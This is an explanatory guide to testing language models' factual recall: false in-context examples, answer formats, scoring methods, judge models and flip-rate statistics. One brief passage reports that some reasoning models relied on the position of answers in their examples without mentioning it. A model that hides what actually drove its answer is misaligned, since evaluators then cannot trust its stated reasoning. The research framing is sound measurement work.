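Removing an example changes the number of examples, but it can also change which one comes right before the question. In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the last example in one condition and the one most similar to the test question in another. Comparing the two shows whether an example's nearness to the question in the prompt matters more than its similarity in topic. A tester can also reshuffle the examples for every question, as *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) did, so that no single order influences the whole result.

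The birthplace examples deliberately change the topic but keep the answer type. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), solved common-sense questions helped a model considerably with arithmetic when both had multiple-choice answers, but much less when the arithmetic called for a different type of answer. Switching from capitals to dates would change both the topic and the answer type.

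Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, which can itself affect the answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) put truthful question-and-answer pairs before questions to Qwen3-32B. The model's answers became more honest, though the gain began to shrink at 32 examples. Most of the improvement came from the longer prompt rather than the content of the examples. Unrelated text of the same length can control for this effect.

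Adding irrelevant text as a control may have little effect on the average accuracy of stronger models. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), it changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b by at most 2.1 points, though individual answers flipped.

### Learning the form without learning the facts

*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* introduced the FACT-BENCH benchmark, which tests how solved examples affect recall. The researchers took triples from Wikidata, kept those whose object appeared in the Wikipedia article on the subject, and used Anthropic's Claude to write a question for each. The benchmark has 20,000 questions about 134 properties in 20 domains. Half the questions concern subjects from the most-viewed quarter of articles in their domain, and the rest concern subjects from the least-viewed quarter.

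The researchers checked 2,000 of the questions by hand and replaced 201 that were ambiguous or that Wikipedia did not support. Even a perfect model would therefore probably score only about 90% on the unchecked questions. They ran 31 models from ten families on the checked set, and the best, GPT-4 as of July 2023, reached 65.90% with ten examples. Models did worse on dates, numbers and obscure subjects, while the domain made less difference.

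They graded each answer by exact match and by substring match. These are some of the scores with no examples and with one:

| Model | Exact match, none | Exact match, one | Substring match, none | Substring match, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 35.25% | 47.15% | 49.20% | 48.45% |
| MPT-7B | 3.45% | 28.85% | 30.35% | 29.85% |
| GPT-4 | 58.60% | 59.85% | 64.65% | 63.20% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.45% | 38.90% | 29.25% | 39.80% |

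A single solved example teaches MPT-7B to stop after the name, which raises its exact-match score by about 25 points. Substring match shows that the model was already giving those answers inside longer replies. LLaMA-65B's twelve-point gain has the same explanation.

Mistral-7B, by contrast, gained about ten points on both measures. One solved question can't have supplied the answers to hundreds of others, so the facts must already have been in the model. The example made them easier to produce, perhaps by making it clear that an answer was expected.

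Adding more examples shortened replies and also slightly raised substring scores. Between one example and ten, LLaMA-65B's substring score rose from 48.45% to 54.10% and GPT-4's from 63.20% to 69.15%. The LLaMA models' exact-match scores leveled off after three to five examples.

An earlier paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), had found examples especially useful for tasks with many possible outputs, including questions a model must answer from memory, and suggested that the examples clarified the answer format. Newer models may need them less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples added little or nothing on mathematics problems for strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B, though this may not hold for factual recall.

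### Ten false answers

For the false-answer experiment, the researchers kept ten example questions and replaced each answer with a random one from the same property. For example, the answer to "In which military branch did Henry Curtis serve?" changed from "Royal Navy" to "United States Marine Corps". LLaMA-65B's exact-match score fell the most, from 52.45% to 29.45%. Falcon-180B fell from 53.45% to 37.05% and LLaMA-33B from 48.90% to 43.20%. Smaller models' scores barely changed, and instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) lost less than the base models they came from.

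Some of the swapped answers were implausible as well as false. One example gave "Tennessee Volunteers football", an American college team, as an Australian rules football club. Another named the Kalem Company, a silent-film studio, as the maker of a car. Some of the drop could therefore come from the implausibility of the answers. Rotating the answers among examples about a single property, as in the capitals table, would avoid this.

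Larger models also know more, so the ten false answers contradicted more of what they had learned. To separate knowledge from size, the researchers chose 32 questions that each model had answered correctly and 32 that it had answered wrongly. They drew false examples from each group separately:

| Model | Number of false examples | Score after false answers to questions it had got right | Score after false answers to questions it had got wrong |
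|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | 10 | 42.20% | 46.25% |
| LLaMA-65B | 10 | 26.60% | 42.90% |
| LLaMA-13B | 32 | 24.45% | 40.80% |
| text-davinci-002 | 10 | 41.60% | 41.30% |
| text-davinci-002 | 20 | 34.10% | 42.80% |
| text-davinci-002 | 32 | 29.95% | 40.55% |

False answers in the solved examples hurt performance most when the model knew the correct ones. The number of false answers also mattered. Ten examples with false answers made no difference to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, but 32 produced a gap of more than ten points. The performance of LLaMA-7B, the smallest model, stayed about the same throughout.

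Questions a model can answer tend to be about better-known subjects, which might itself affect scores. But with true answers restored, the two groups of examples gave similar scores. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on three sets of questions with several right answers. Choosing true examples that the model could answer fully, partly or not at all changed its exact-match score by at most 1.5 points, compared with the 16.3-point gap for LLaMA-65B above. The partly answerable examples usually gave the best score.

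The paper's baseline scores differ slightly between its main results and its follow-up. With ten true examples, LLaMA-33B scores 48.90% in the main results and 48.30% in the follow-up, and LLaMA-13B scores 41.20% and 41.29%. The last figure can't be exact, because scores on 2,000 questions must be multiples of 0.05%. These differences are too small to cast doubt on the large drops, but LLaMA-33B loses only about two points after false answers to unknown questions, so the choice of baseline matters there.

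LLaMA-65B still lost almost ten points when the solved examples gave false answers to questions it had got wrong. It may have stored some of those facts but failed to recall them with that one wording, or it may have detected that the answers were strange.

### Why random labels did so little harm

These results seem to contradict a well-known earlier finding. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 solved examples of tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, but replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested six language models, each used in two ways, which the paper counts as twelve models.

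Other changes lowered accuracy more. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. When the prompt contained only texts or only labels, accuracy was about the same as with no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed the model which labels were available, what the texts looked like and what format the pairs took.

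Random labels make the examples much less false than FACT-BENCH's. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so about eight of 16 examples are still correct. Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of four setups, these examples kept at least 92% of their benefit, but in the fourth, GPT-J's classification accuracy fell by nearly 10%.

The number of possible answers also matters. Two examples labelled "positive" and "negative" show the model every possible answer, even if the labels are wrong, so it only has to choose between them. But ten examples giving the birthplaces of Henry Curtis and others reveal almost nothing about where someone else was born, which the model has to recall from memory. A false example can still show the form and type of an answer, but it can't narrow down the candidates of that type.

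Prior knowledge probably explains the rest. A model can only detect that the examples are false if it has learned the true answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this on tasks with two labels by reversing every label, so that positive reviews became "negative". The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. PaLM models without instruction tuning fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions never dropped clearly below guessing.

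Min and colleagues expected their result to extend to open-ended answers but did not test this. They noted that it is hard to make answers wrong without also changing what they look like. FACT-BENCH attempted this, imperfectly, by swapping answers within a property, and the prediction failed for large models.

### Lost facts or imitated falsehoods

The FACT-BENCH paper describes using false examples about known facts as "essentially teaching LLMs to lie", but exact-match scores can't establish that. The false examples may have prevented the model from recalling the facts, so that it tried to give the true answer and failed. Or it could still recall the facts but gave false answers because the examples seemed to call for them.

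The follow-up experiment favours the imitation explanation. False answers did more harm when the model knew the true ones, so it must have drawn on that knowledge while processing the examples. It could therefore still retrieve those facts, but the result is weaker evidence that it could retrieve the answers to the test questions.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied how eleven models processed false labels by reading off the answer each model would have given after every layer, or stage of computation. Accuracy was similar with true and false examples in the early layers, then diverged sharply. Skipping everything after layer 16 in GPT-J raised its accuracy after false labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing five late attention heads, which copied labels from the false examples, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples.

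This partly supports the idea that the model starts towards the right answer and then switches to imitating the examples. GPT-J scored 65.5% with true labels, so skipping the late layers recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the same step recovered less than one point. The tasks were also all classification, where a model can copy a wrong label from the prompt, whereas a wrong birthplace in one example is seldom a plausible answer about someone else.

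Related evidence on factual recall comes from putting false claims in the question itself. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small open model, on such questions. The model repeated the false claim in 29 of 125 cases, and in 25 of those the researchers could still read the true answer from its internal state.

Examples in the prompt can change what an internal measurement means. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. A tester who trusted the probe would have concluded that the model had lost or revised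 its factual knowledge. Training the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts removes this error, but they found that even the improved probe could reverse during long role-plays.

True examples can also lower a probe's accuracy. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained a probe to predict whether Gemma 2 2B could recall a fact. It was right 82.0% of the time on plain prompts, 75.3% after true examples about other subjects and 65.0% after true examples about the same subject. The proper baseline for a prompt with false examples is therefore a prompt with true ones.

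### An experiment that would separate them

The simplest test changes only what the prompt asks for. The tester runs one set of prompts with ten true examples and another with ten false ones, each with and without this sentence before the final question: "The answers above may be wrong. Give the true answer to the next question." If the sentence raises accuracy after false examples to the level seen after true ones, the model could still recall the facts despite the false examples. If accuracy stays low, the result is unclear, because the model may have ignored the sentence, as base models like LLaMA-65B often would.

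*MIR-Bench* (2025) used a similar design for pattern-finding tasks. It gave 15 models between 64 and 1,024 examples, some of them wrong. Some prompts had no warning about the errors, others warned that some examples were wrong, and others gave the exact number. The models were fairly robust to the errors, but results on pattern-finding are weak evidence about recall of stored facts.

The false examples have to stay in the prompt during such a test. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), three small models that had adopted a false claim answered 108 of 115 questions correctly when the researchers repeated the original request. Such recovery is informative only if the false claim is still in the prompt. A fresh prompt removes the claim, and because prompting doesn't change the parameters, the old answer should return under either explanation.

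A test with two options can show imitation directly. Every example offers a true and a false answer and marks the false one as correct, with the position of the true answer balanced. Then comes a new question in the same form. Suppose a model can recall a share r of the facts and guesses on the rest:

| What the false examples do | Expected accuracy | With r = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 + r)/2 | 80% |
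| Make every fact unreachable | 1/2 | 50% |
| Make the model choose the false option whenever it knows the true one | (1 − r)/2 | 20% |

A model that has lost the facts can't score well below 50%, because giving wrong answers that consistently requires information about the right ones. Text-davinci-002 scored 22.5% on reversed labels, so it could still tell the two classes apart, which makes imitation the more likely explanation for its losses on FACT-BENCH too. A score near 50% would be harder to interpret, since a model that followed the examples half the time would also score about 50%. The added sentence helps in that case because it should raise the score of a model that is imitating the examples, but not of one that has lost the facts.

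### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the false-answer experiment on current assistants or reasoning models. Recent work on false examples mostly uses classification and small open models. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples of each of eight tasks. Average accuracy was 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with correct labels and 52.8% with systematically wrong ones. On one set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, close to guessing.

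Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn reversed labels, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) graded models against the reversed labels and found that even those of about 1.3 billion parameters improved with more examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more examples to adopt reversed labels than a persona. An experiment that stops at eight or ten examples may therefore miss an effect that appears at 32, as it would have with text-davinci-002.

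Reasoning models are another source of evidence, because they may write that the examples look wrong before they answer. A tester can count how often this happens and how often the final answer is then true. The absence of such a comment is weaker evidence, because some models in the ABCD study used the position of the answers in their examples without mentioning it.

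## Changing the form of the answer and the way it is graded

Solved examples show a model what form its answer should take. A tester can also change the form directly, by asking for an option letter, a missing word or a free answer. The fact being tested stays the same, but each form requires different things of the model and needs a suitable grading method.

### One fact in five formats

| Format | What the model gets | Expected answer | What it needs besides the fact |
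|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | The question, with Kraków at A, Gdańsk at B, Warsaw at C and Poznań at D | C | The link between the city and its letter |
| Scored option text | The question, while the tester compares the probabilities of the four names | Warsaw, as the most probable | Familiarity with the tester's wording of the answer |
| Sentence completion | "The capital of Poland is" | Warsaw | A cue that a name should come next |
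| Gap-fill | "___ is the capital of Poland." | Warsaw | An understanding of what the blank means |
| Short free answer | "What is the capital of Poland?" | Warsaw | The right name out of all possible ones, at the right level of detail |

A completion can miss the expected answer without any failure of recall. For example, a model might continue "The capital of Poland is" with "a city on the Vistula", which is true but doesn't name Warsaw. Gap-fill questions suited BERT, which fills in blanks, but a model that writes from left to right has to read the whole sentence and then supply the missing word.

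Recognising an answer is usually easier than producing it, because the options exclude most of the wrong answers a model might otherwise give. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 45% and Canberra 30%, so it answers Sydney when it has no options. If the options are Canberra, Perth, Hobart and Darwin, it will probably pick Canberra, but if Sydney is among them, it will probably fail again. The result therefore depends heavily on the wrong options. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) also cites evidence that models sometimes just choose the least wrong option.

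*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six commercial models on 150 news questions, once with five answer options and once without. Without options, accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o-mini. Blind guessing among five options adds at most 20 points, so the options probably helped GPT-4o-mini in some other way too. The models could search the web, so these figures don't measure recall alone.

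Multiple-choice options don't always help. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six clinical cases, with both free answers and multiple choice, and the two formats gave different results in 16 of the 42 comparisons. In ten of these the model passed only with a free answer, and in six only with multiple choice. But six of the ten came from a single case about the cervical spine, so this is weak evidence about formats in general.

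*EduArt* (2026) reports larger differences. GPT-5.5's accuracy on art history varied by 45.9 points across seven formats, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's by 29.4. But each question appears in only one format, so part of the spread could be due to some formats having harder questions. A perturbation test avoids this problem by asking about the same fact in every format.

### Three ways to score multiple choice

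If a tester has access to a model's probabilities, the model doesn't have to write anything. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, describe three ways of reading off its choice:

| Method | What the prompt shows | Which probability decides |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol scoring | The question and all the options | That of the option's letter |
| Hybrid scoring | The question and all the options | That of the option's text |
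| Cloze scoring | The question without the list of options | That of the option's text |

The two text methods have to adjust for length, because each extra token tends to make a text less probable. Testers therefore often compare

(1/nᵢ) log P(aᵢ | prompt)

where aᵢ is the text of an option and nᵢ its length in tokens or characters. Say one option has two tokens and a total log-probability of −3, while another has four tokens and a total of −4. The first wins on the totals, but the second wins on the averages (−1 against −1.5). The adjustment alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

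With symbol scoring, any bias the model has toward particular letters can affect the result. Cloze scoring removes the letters, but a model that has learned the fact may still fail because the tester phrased the answer oddly. Cloze scoring also doesn't work for an option like "None of the above", which makes no sense without the list.

Alzahrani and colleagues compared 11 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, mostly on MMLU. Symbol scoring generally gave the highest accuracy and the strongest preferences for particular options. Cloze scoring nearly removed those preferences, but models tended to score poorly with it. Yi-6B, third in the original ranking, fell to seventh or eighth when the researchers switched to cloze scoring or replaced the letters with rare symbols. Across all their changes, models moved by up to eight places. Other edits, such as writing "Correct Answer:" instead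 of "Answer:", hardly mattered. The researchers recommended hybrid scoring as a compromise, but it didn't make the rankings fully stable. These models are long out of date, but a ranking still means little unless the tester names the scoring method.

The wording of the options can also favour one model over another. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both should have learned the same facts. They tested each in its own language on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. When they graded the models by comparing the probabilities of the option texts, the one-billion-parameter English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%. When the models had to write their answers, the gap disappeared and accuracy fell by about half, to 33.1% and 33.2%. Some of that drop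 probably comes from the difficulty of producing an answer, and some from the grading, which accepted only exact matches.

The researchers then replaced each right answer with its most probable paraphrase and left the wrong options alone. Accuracy rose by about 8 to 14 points, depending on model size. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because choosing the most probable version of the right answer can only raise accuracy. Doing the same to the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. Their method, ParaEval, therefore scores every option by its most probable paraphrase. This brought the gap between models with the same knowledge below one point on every benchmark.

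### Edits that leave the required knowledge unchanged

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *PertEval*, tested six models on 1,221 MMLU questions from four subjects. They made six edits that should not affect what a model needs to know:

| Edit | Change in GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy | Average change across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | −6.6 points | −4.1 points |
| Reverse the order of the options | −2.1 | −1.0 |
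| Write "A)" instead of "A" | −1.4 | −11.5 |
| Label the options U to X | −2.9 | −0.6 |
| Judge each option true or false | −2.1 | −10.8 |
| Put the options before the question | −11.2 | −16.4 |

GPT-4-Turbo answered 81.3% of the original questions correctly. When the researchers combined all six edits, it answered both the original and the edited version correctly for only 55.5% of questions. Lucky guesses explain little of this drop. By the same calculation as for reordered options, a model that reaches 81.3% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest should get both versions right for 76.6% of questions.

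Li, Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the right options without mastering the knowledge behind them. But their prompt asked for the "correct option(s)", although only one was right, and a model that picked the right option plus another got no credit. GPT-4-Turbo did this on 12% of the original questions and 21.7% of the changed ones. Counting those answers as right would shrink its drop in accuracy across all questions from 21.2 points to 11.5, but would be too lenient, since a model could always be right by picking every option. Telling the model that exactly one option is correct would be better.

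The bracket lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from about 36% to about 8%. Picking one option at random would score 25%, so a loss of knowledge can't explain a score this low. More likely, the bracket led the model to select several options or to write something the grading script couldn't read.

To check that the edits were harmless, the researchers asked people to rate them and gave GPT-4-Turbo edited versions of questions that all the models had answered correctly. The second check is partly circular, because it treats stable answers as evidence that an edit is fair, when the edit is meant to test whether answers are stable. Putting the options first lowered accuracy by 11.5 points on the world history questions in this set. They kept that edit anyway, which is reasonable because it removes no information.

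**Converting the question, 2025.** Takizawa, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *MCQFormatBench*, changed the form of the question and kept the multiple-choice answer. They took 600 MMLU questions, made up of 200 ordinary questions, 200 sentences to continue and 200 sentences with gaps, and converted them from one form to another. For example, "An oocyte is", with four possible endings, became "Which of the following is correct?", with four full sentences. These are the scores before and after conversion to a question, with five solved examples in the prompt:

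| Model | Sentence to continue | Same item as a question | Sentence with gaps | Same item as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 75.5% | 73.5% | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.5% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.0% | 68.0% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 56.0% | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.5% | 76.0% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5% | 57.0% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
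| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.5% | 33.5% | 52.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.5% | 85.5% | 80.0% | 89.5% |

Each group has 200 questions, so a change of two or three points is only four to six questions, and many of these differences could be due to chance. The large drops in Mistral-7B-Instruct and the gains in GPT-4.1 are less likely to be chance.

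The converted questions are also longer. As a control, Takizawa and colleagues kept the questions in their original form and added meaningless characters to match the new length. Llama-3-70B scored 80.2% on the original set, 79.1% across all the format conversions, and 77.6% with the added characters. The extra length could therefore account for much of the small drop after conversion.

GPT-4.1's gains may partly reflect the grading. The model often surrounded its answer with other text, so it scored 0.0% on the original questions when the grading rule accepted only a bare letter. The scores in the table come from a looser rule that treated the first option letter in the reply as the answer, which gave 77.8% on the full original set. Comparing the probabilities of the letters gave 83.5% on the same questions.

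### The case against rigid grading

Much of the reported sensitivity to prompts may come from the grading rather than the models, as *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues. Depending on the prompt, a model that knows the answer may write "C", "Warsaw" or "I have chosen option C". A rigid grading rule accepts some of these and rejects others, which makes a change of phrasing look like a loss of knowledge.

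The researchers tested seven models, including Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested reply format. The researchers first used conventional scoring, which for multiple choice meant comparing the probabilities of the options. They then had the models write their answers and gave each one to a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with the question and the reference answer.

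On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible for 12 scores with so small a standard deviation, though a range of 1.7 points would fit.

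The models' ranking also became steadier. The researchers compared the rankings under each pair of templates using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two orders are identical. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Conventional scoring, which compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply, could fail here. If the answer template is "I have chosen option C", the most probable first word is "I", so those probabilities may reveal little about which option the model would go on to name.

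The pattern also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, for which the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. The argument also fits MPT-7B's results on FACT-BENCH, where exact match missed right answers that substring match found.

A judge isn't always necessary, however. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers replaced the scoring rule with a judge and also let the models write out their answers, so a careful rule applied to the written answers might have worked as well.

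### What better grading can't explain

Better grading can't explain why a model answers "Warsaw" to one prompt and "Kraków" to the next, because any reasonable grader will treat those as different answers.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Across the benchmarks, 73% of the questions got the same grade every time. The share ranged from 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. For the other 27% of questions, the template affected whether the answer was right, though the researchers present the result as evidence of stability.

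Even the 88% of grades that stayed the same are weaker evidence of reliable recall than they seem. The SimpleQA templates only added an introductory sentence and left the question unchanged. GPT-4.1-mini, the model tested, answered just 15.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly in a test by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, so most of the unchanged grades were probably repeated failures. Changes on 12% of the questions are a lot for a model that can answer so few.

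The rankings were also less stable on harder questions. On GPQA, the correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Adding the three commercial models raised it to 0.90, perhaps because stronger models outscore weaker ones under almost any template.

Faghih and colleagues provide the best evidence that flips still occur with better grading. They reworded questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and two mathematics benchmarks, and had 13 models answer freely with random sampling turned off. They graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across wordings on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting grades. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, date from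 2025, so current models may be more consistent.

**Errors by the judge.** *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) added more and more factual errors to correct answers a few sentences long. Six open models acting as judges ranked the damaged answers less accurately than methods that split an answer into claims and checked each one. The rank correlations between score and damage were −0.70 to −0.86 for the judges and −0.94 to −0.96 for the other methods, where −1 is a perfect ranking.

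Short answers are easier to grade. On SimpleQA, the judge that Hua and colleagues used agreed almost perfectly with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, kappa was only 0.67.

A judge can also be sensitive to the wording of its prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two replies under two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini chose the same reply under both sets on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found low agreement when it reworded the judge's instructions. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better reply is more subjective than comparing a city with a reference answer. Still, a tester who changes the judge's prompt halfway through a test may create flips.

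Even an accurate judge can distort the results when real changes are rare. Suppose the judge misgrades 2% of answers at random. Two answers that are both right or both wrong will then get different grades 3.9% of the time (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). If the model really changes between right and wrong on 5% of questions, the tester will see changes on about 8.5%, and more than four in ten of those will be grading errors.

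### A grading procedure

1. **List the accepted answers before running the model.** For Warsaw, these would include "Warszawa" and "Warsaw, Poland". When Janeiro and colleagues accepted several phrasings of each written answer, the gap between their English and Spanish models disappeared on one set of general-knowledge questions and shrank on another. The list should not include vaguer answers, such as "a city in Poland".

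2. **Convert every answer to the same form.** If Warsaw is option C, record a reply of "C" as "Warsaw". The tester can then compare it directly with a free answer.

3. **Use a fixed rule first and a judge for the rest.** The rule should look for the final answer, because a plain substring match would accept "The capital is Kraków, not Warsaw." The judge should see the question, the reference answer and the reply, with instructions to compare the two answers and not to solve the question itself. Grading identical answers to the same question only once prevents the judge from giving them different grades.

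4. **Keep refusals and unreadable outputs separate from wrong answers.** In the test by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-3.5's original grade on SimpleQA differed from its most common grade on 21.8% of questions. It was right on 9.1% of the original questions, and "correct" was the most common grade for 6.8%. Changes to or from "correct" can therefore account for at most 15.9 points. On at least 5.9% of questions, the model must have moved between giving a wrong answer and not attempting one, which a simple right-or-wrong grade would hide.

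5. **Grade the original and changed prompts by the same rule.** This means the same list of answers, the same judge and the same instructions, without telling the judge which prompt produced the answer. If the rule needs correcting, regrade both sets.

6. **Check a random sample of flips by hand.** If 30 of 100 sampled flips turn out to be grading errors, a reported flip rate of 10% is really closer to 7%. It is worth checking some apparently unchanged answers too, because a loose rule can miss real flips.

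## Measuring the shift and testing it against a control

Grading the answers shows which questions the model got right before and after each change. The tester still has to measure how far the answers shifted and how much of that shift the intended change caused.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right. The tester then makes an index change by moving every right answer to another letter. Of the 800 right answers, 90 become wrong, and 50 of the 200 wrong answers become right:

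| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 710 | 90 |
| **Wrong before** | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy falls by four points, from 80% to 76%, although correctness changes on 140 questions.

### What each measure counts

Suppose also that on 30 of the 150 questions the model gets wrong both times, it switches from one wrong answer to another. The usual measures then give:

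| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | −4 points | Losses that gains cancel out |
| Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right counts | 90 and 50 | Switches between wrong answers |
| Flip rate | 17% | Whether the new answers are better or worse |
| Right under every version | 71% | Facts the model recalls in only some versions |
| Divergence between answer distributions | Depends on the probabilities | Whether the shift is towards the right answer |

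Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues point out in *POSIX* (2024) that accuracy can't distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer each time. Flip rate can distinguish them because it measures how often the answer changes. But a flip is a fault only when the answer should stay the same. When the expected answer changes, the tester should count correct new answers.

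"Flip rate" also has several definitions. Counting every changed answer gives 17%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, count only changes between right and wrong, which would give 14%. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, count only changes from right to wrong, which would give 9%. Dividing those 90 changes by the 800 questions the model first answered correctly gives 11.3%. Han and colleagues report that rewriting numbers, such as "$5" as "5 dollars", made Mistral-7B flip on 63.1% of school arithmetic problems. Because they leave out changes from wrong to right and use no control edit, we can't tell from that figure how far accuracy fell or how much of the fall the number format caused.

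The share of facts a model gets right under every version is a strict measure of recall. Faghih and colleagues compare it with the share the model gets right under at least one version, here 85%, and call the difference the reliability gap. The gap depends on the number of versions, as does a flip rate across option orders.

Accuracy and flip rate can change independently. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write an answer, which a model then matched to the options. On 1,140 MMLU questions, this lowered the flip rate across option orders from 20.3% to 12.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 82%.

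A four-point fall also means more for a weak model than for a strong one. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) therefore reports how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains:

R = 100 × (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

With four options, chance is 25%, so the model that falls from 80% to 76% keeps 92.7% of its above-chance accuracy. A model that fell from 40% to 36% would keep only 73.3%.

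### Divergence between answer distributions

If the tester can see the probabilities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far they moved on each question. Let P(k) be the probability of answer k before the change, Q(k) its probability afterwards, and M the average of the two distributions. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. After an index change, the tester has to match the probabilities by city and not by letter, as when counting flips.

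Suppose there are only two possible answers. If the probability of "Warsaw" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer doesn't flip and the JSD is 0.021. If it falls from 55% to 45%, the answer flips but the JSD is only 0.007, about a third as large.

JSD works well when the answer is one letter or one word. For longer answers, Chatterjee and colleagues take the answer a model gave to one prompt and measure how much the answer's log-probability per token changes under another prompt with the same meaning. Their index averages this change over all pairs of prompts. For Llama-2-7B on MMLU, the index was 1.12 for changes of template and 0.16 for paraphrases. Like JSD, it does not measure whether the answers are right.

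### Testing the fall in accuracy

If the index change had no overall effect on accuracy, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the 140 changed questions should split into about 70 of each. McNemar's test, from 1947, measures how far the actual split departs from that:

χ² = (90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) ≈ 11.4

If the change had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of at least 11.4 about seven times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0007). The formula excludes the 860 questions whose correctness stayed the same, because they favour neither version.

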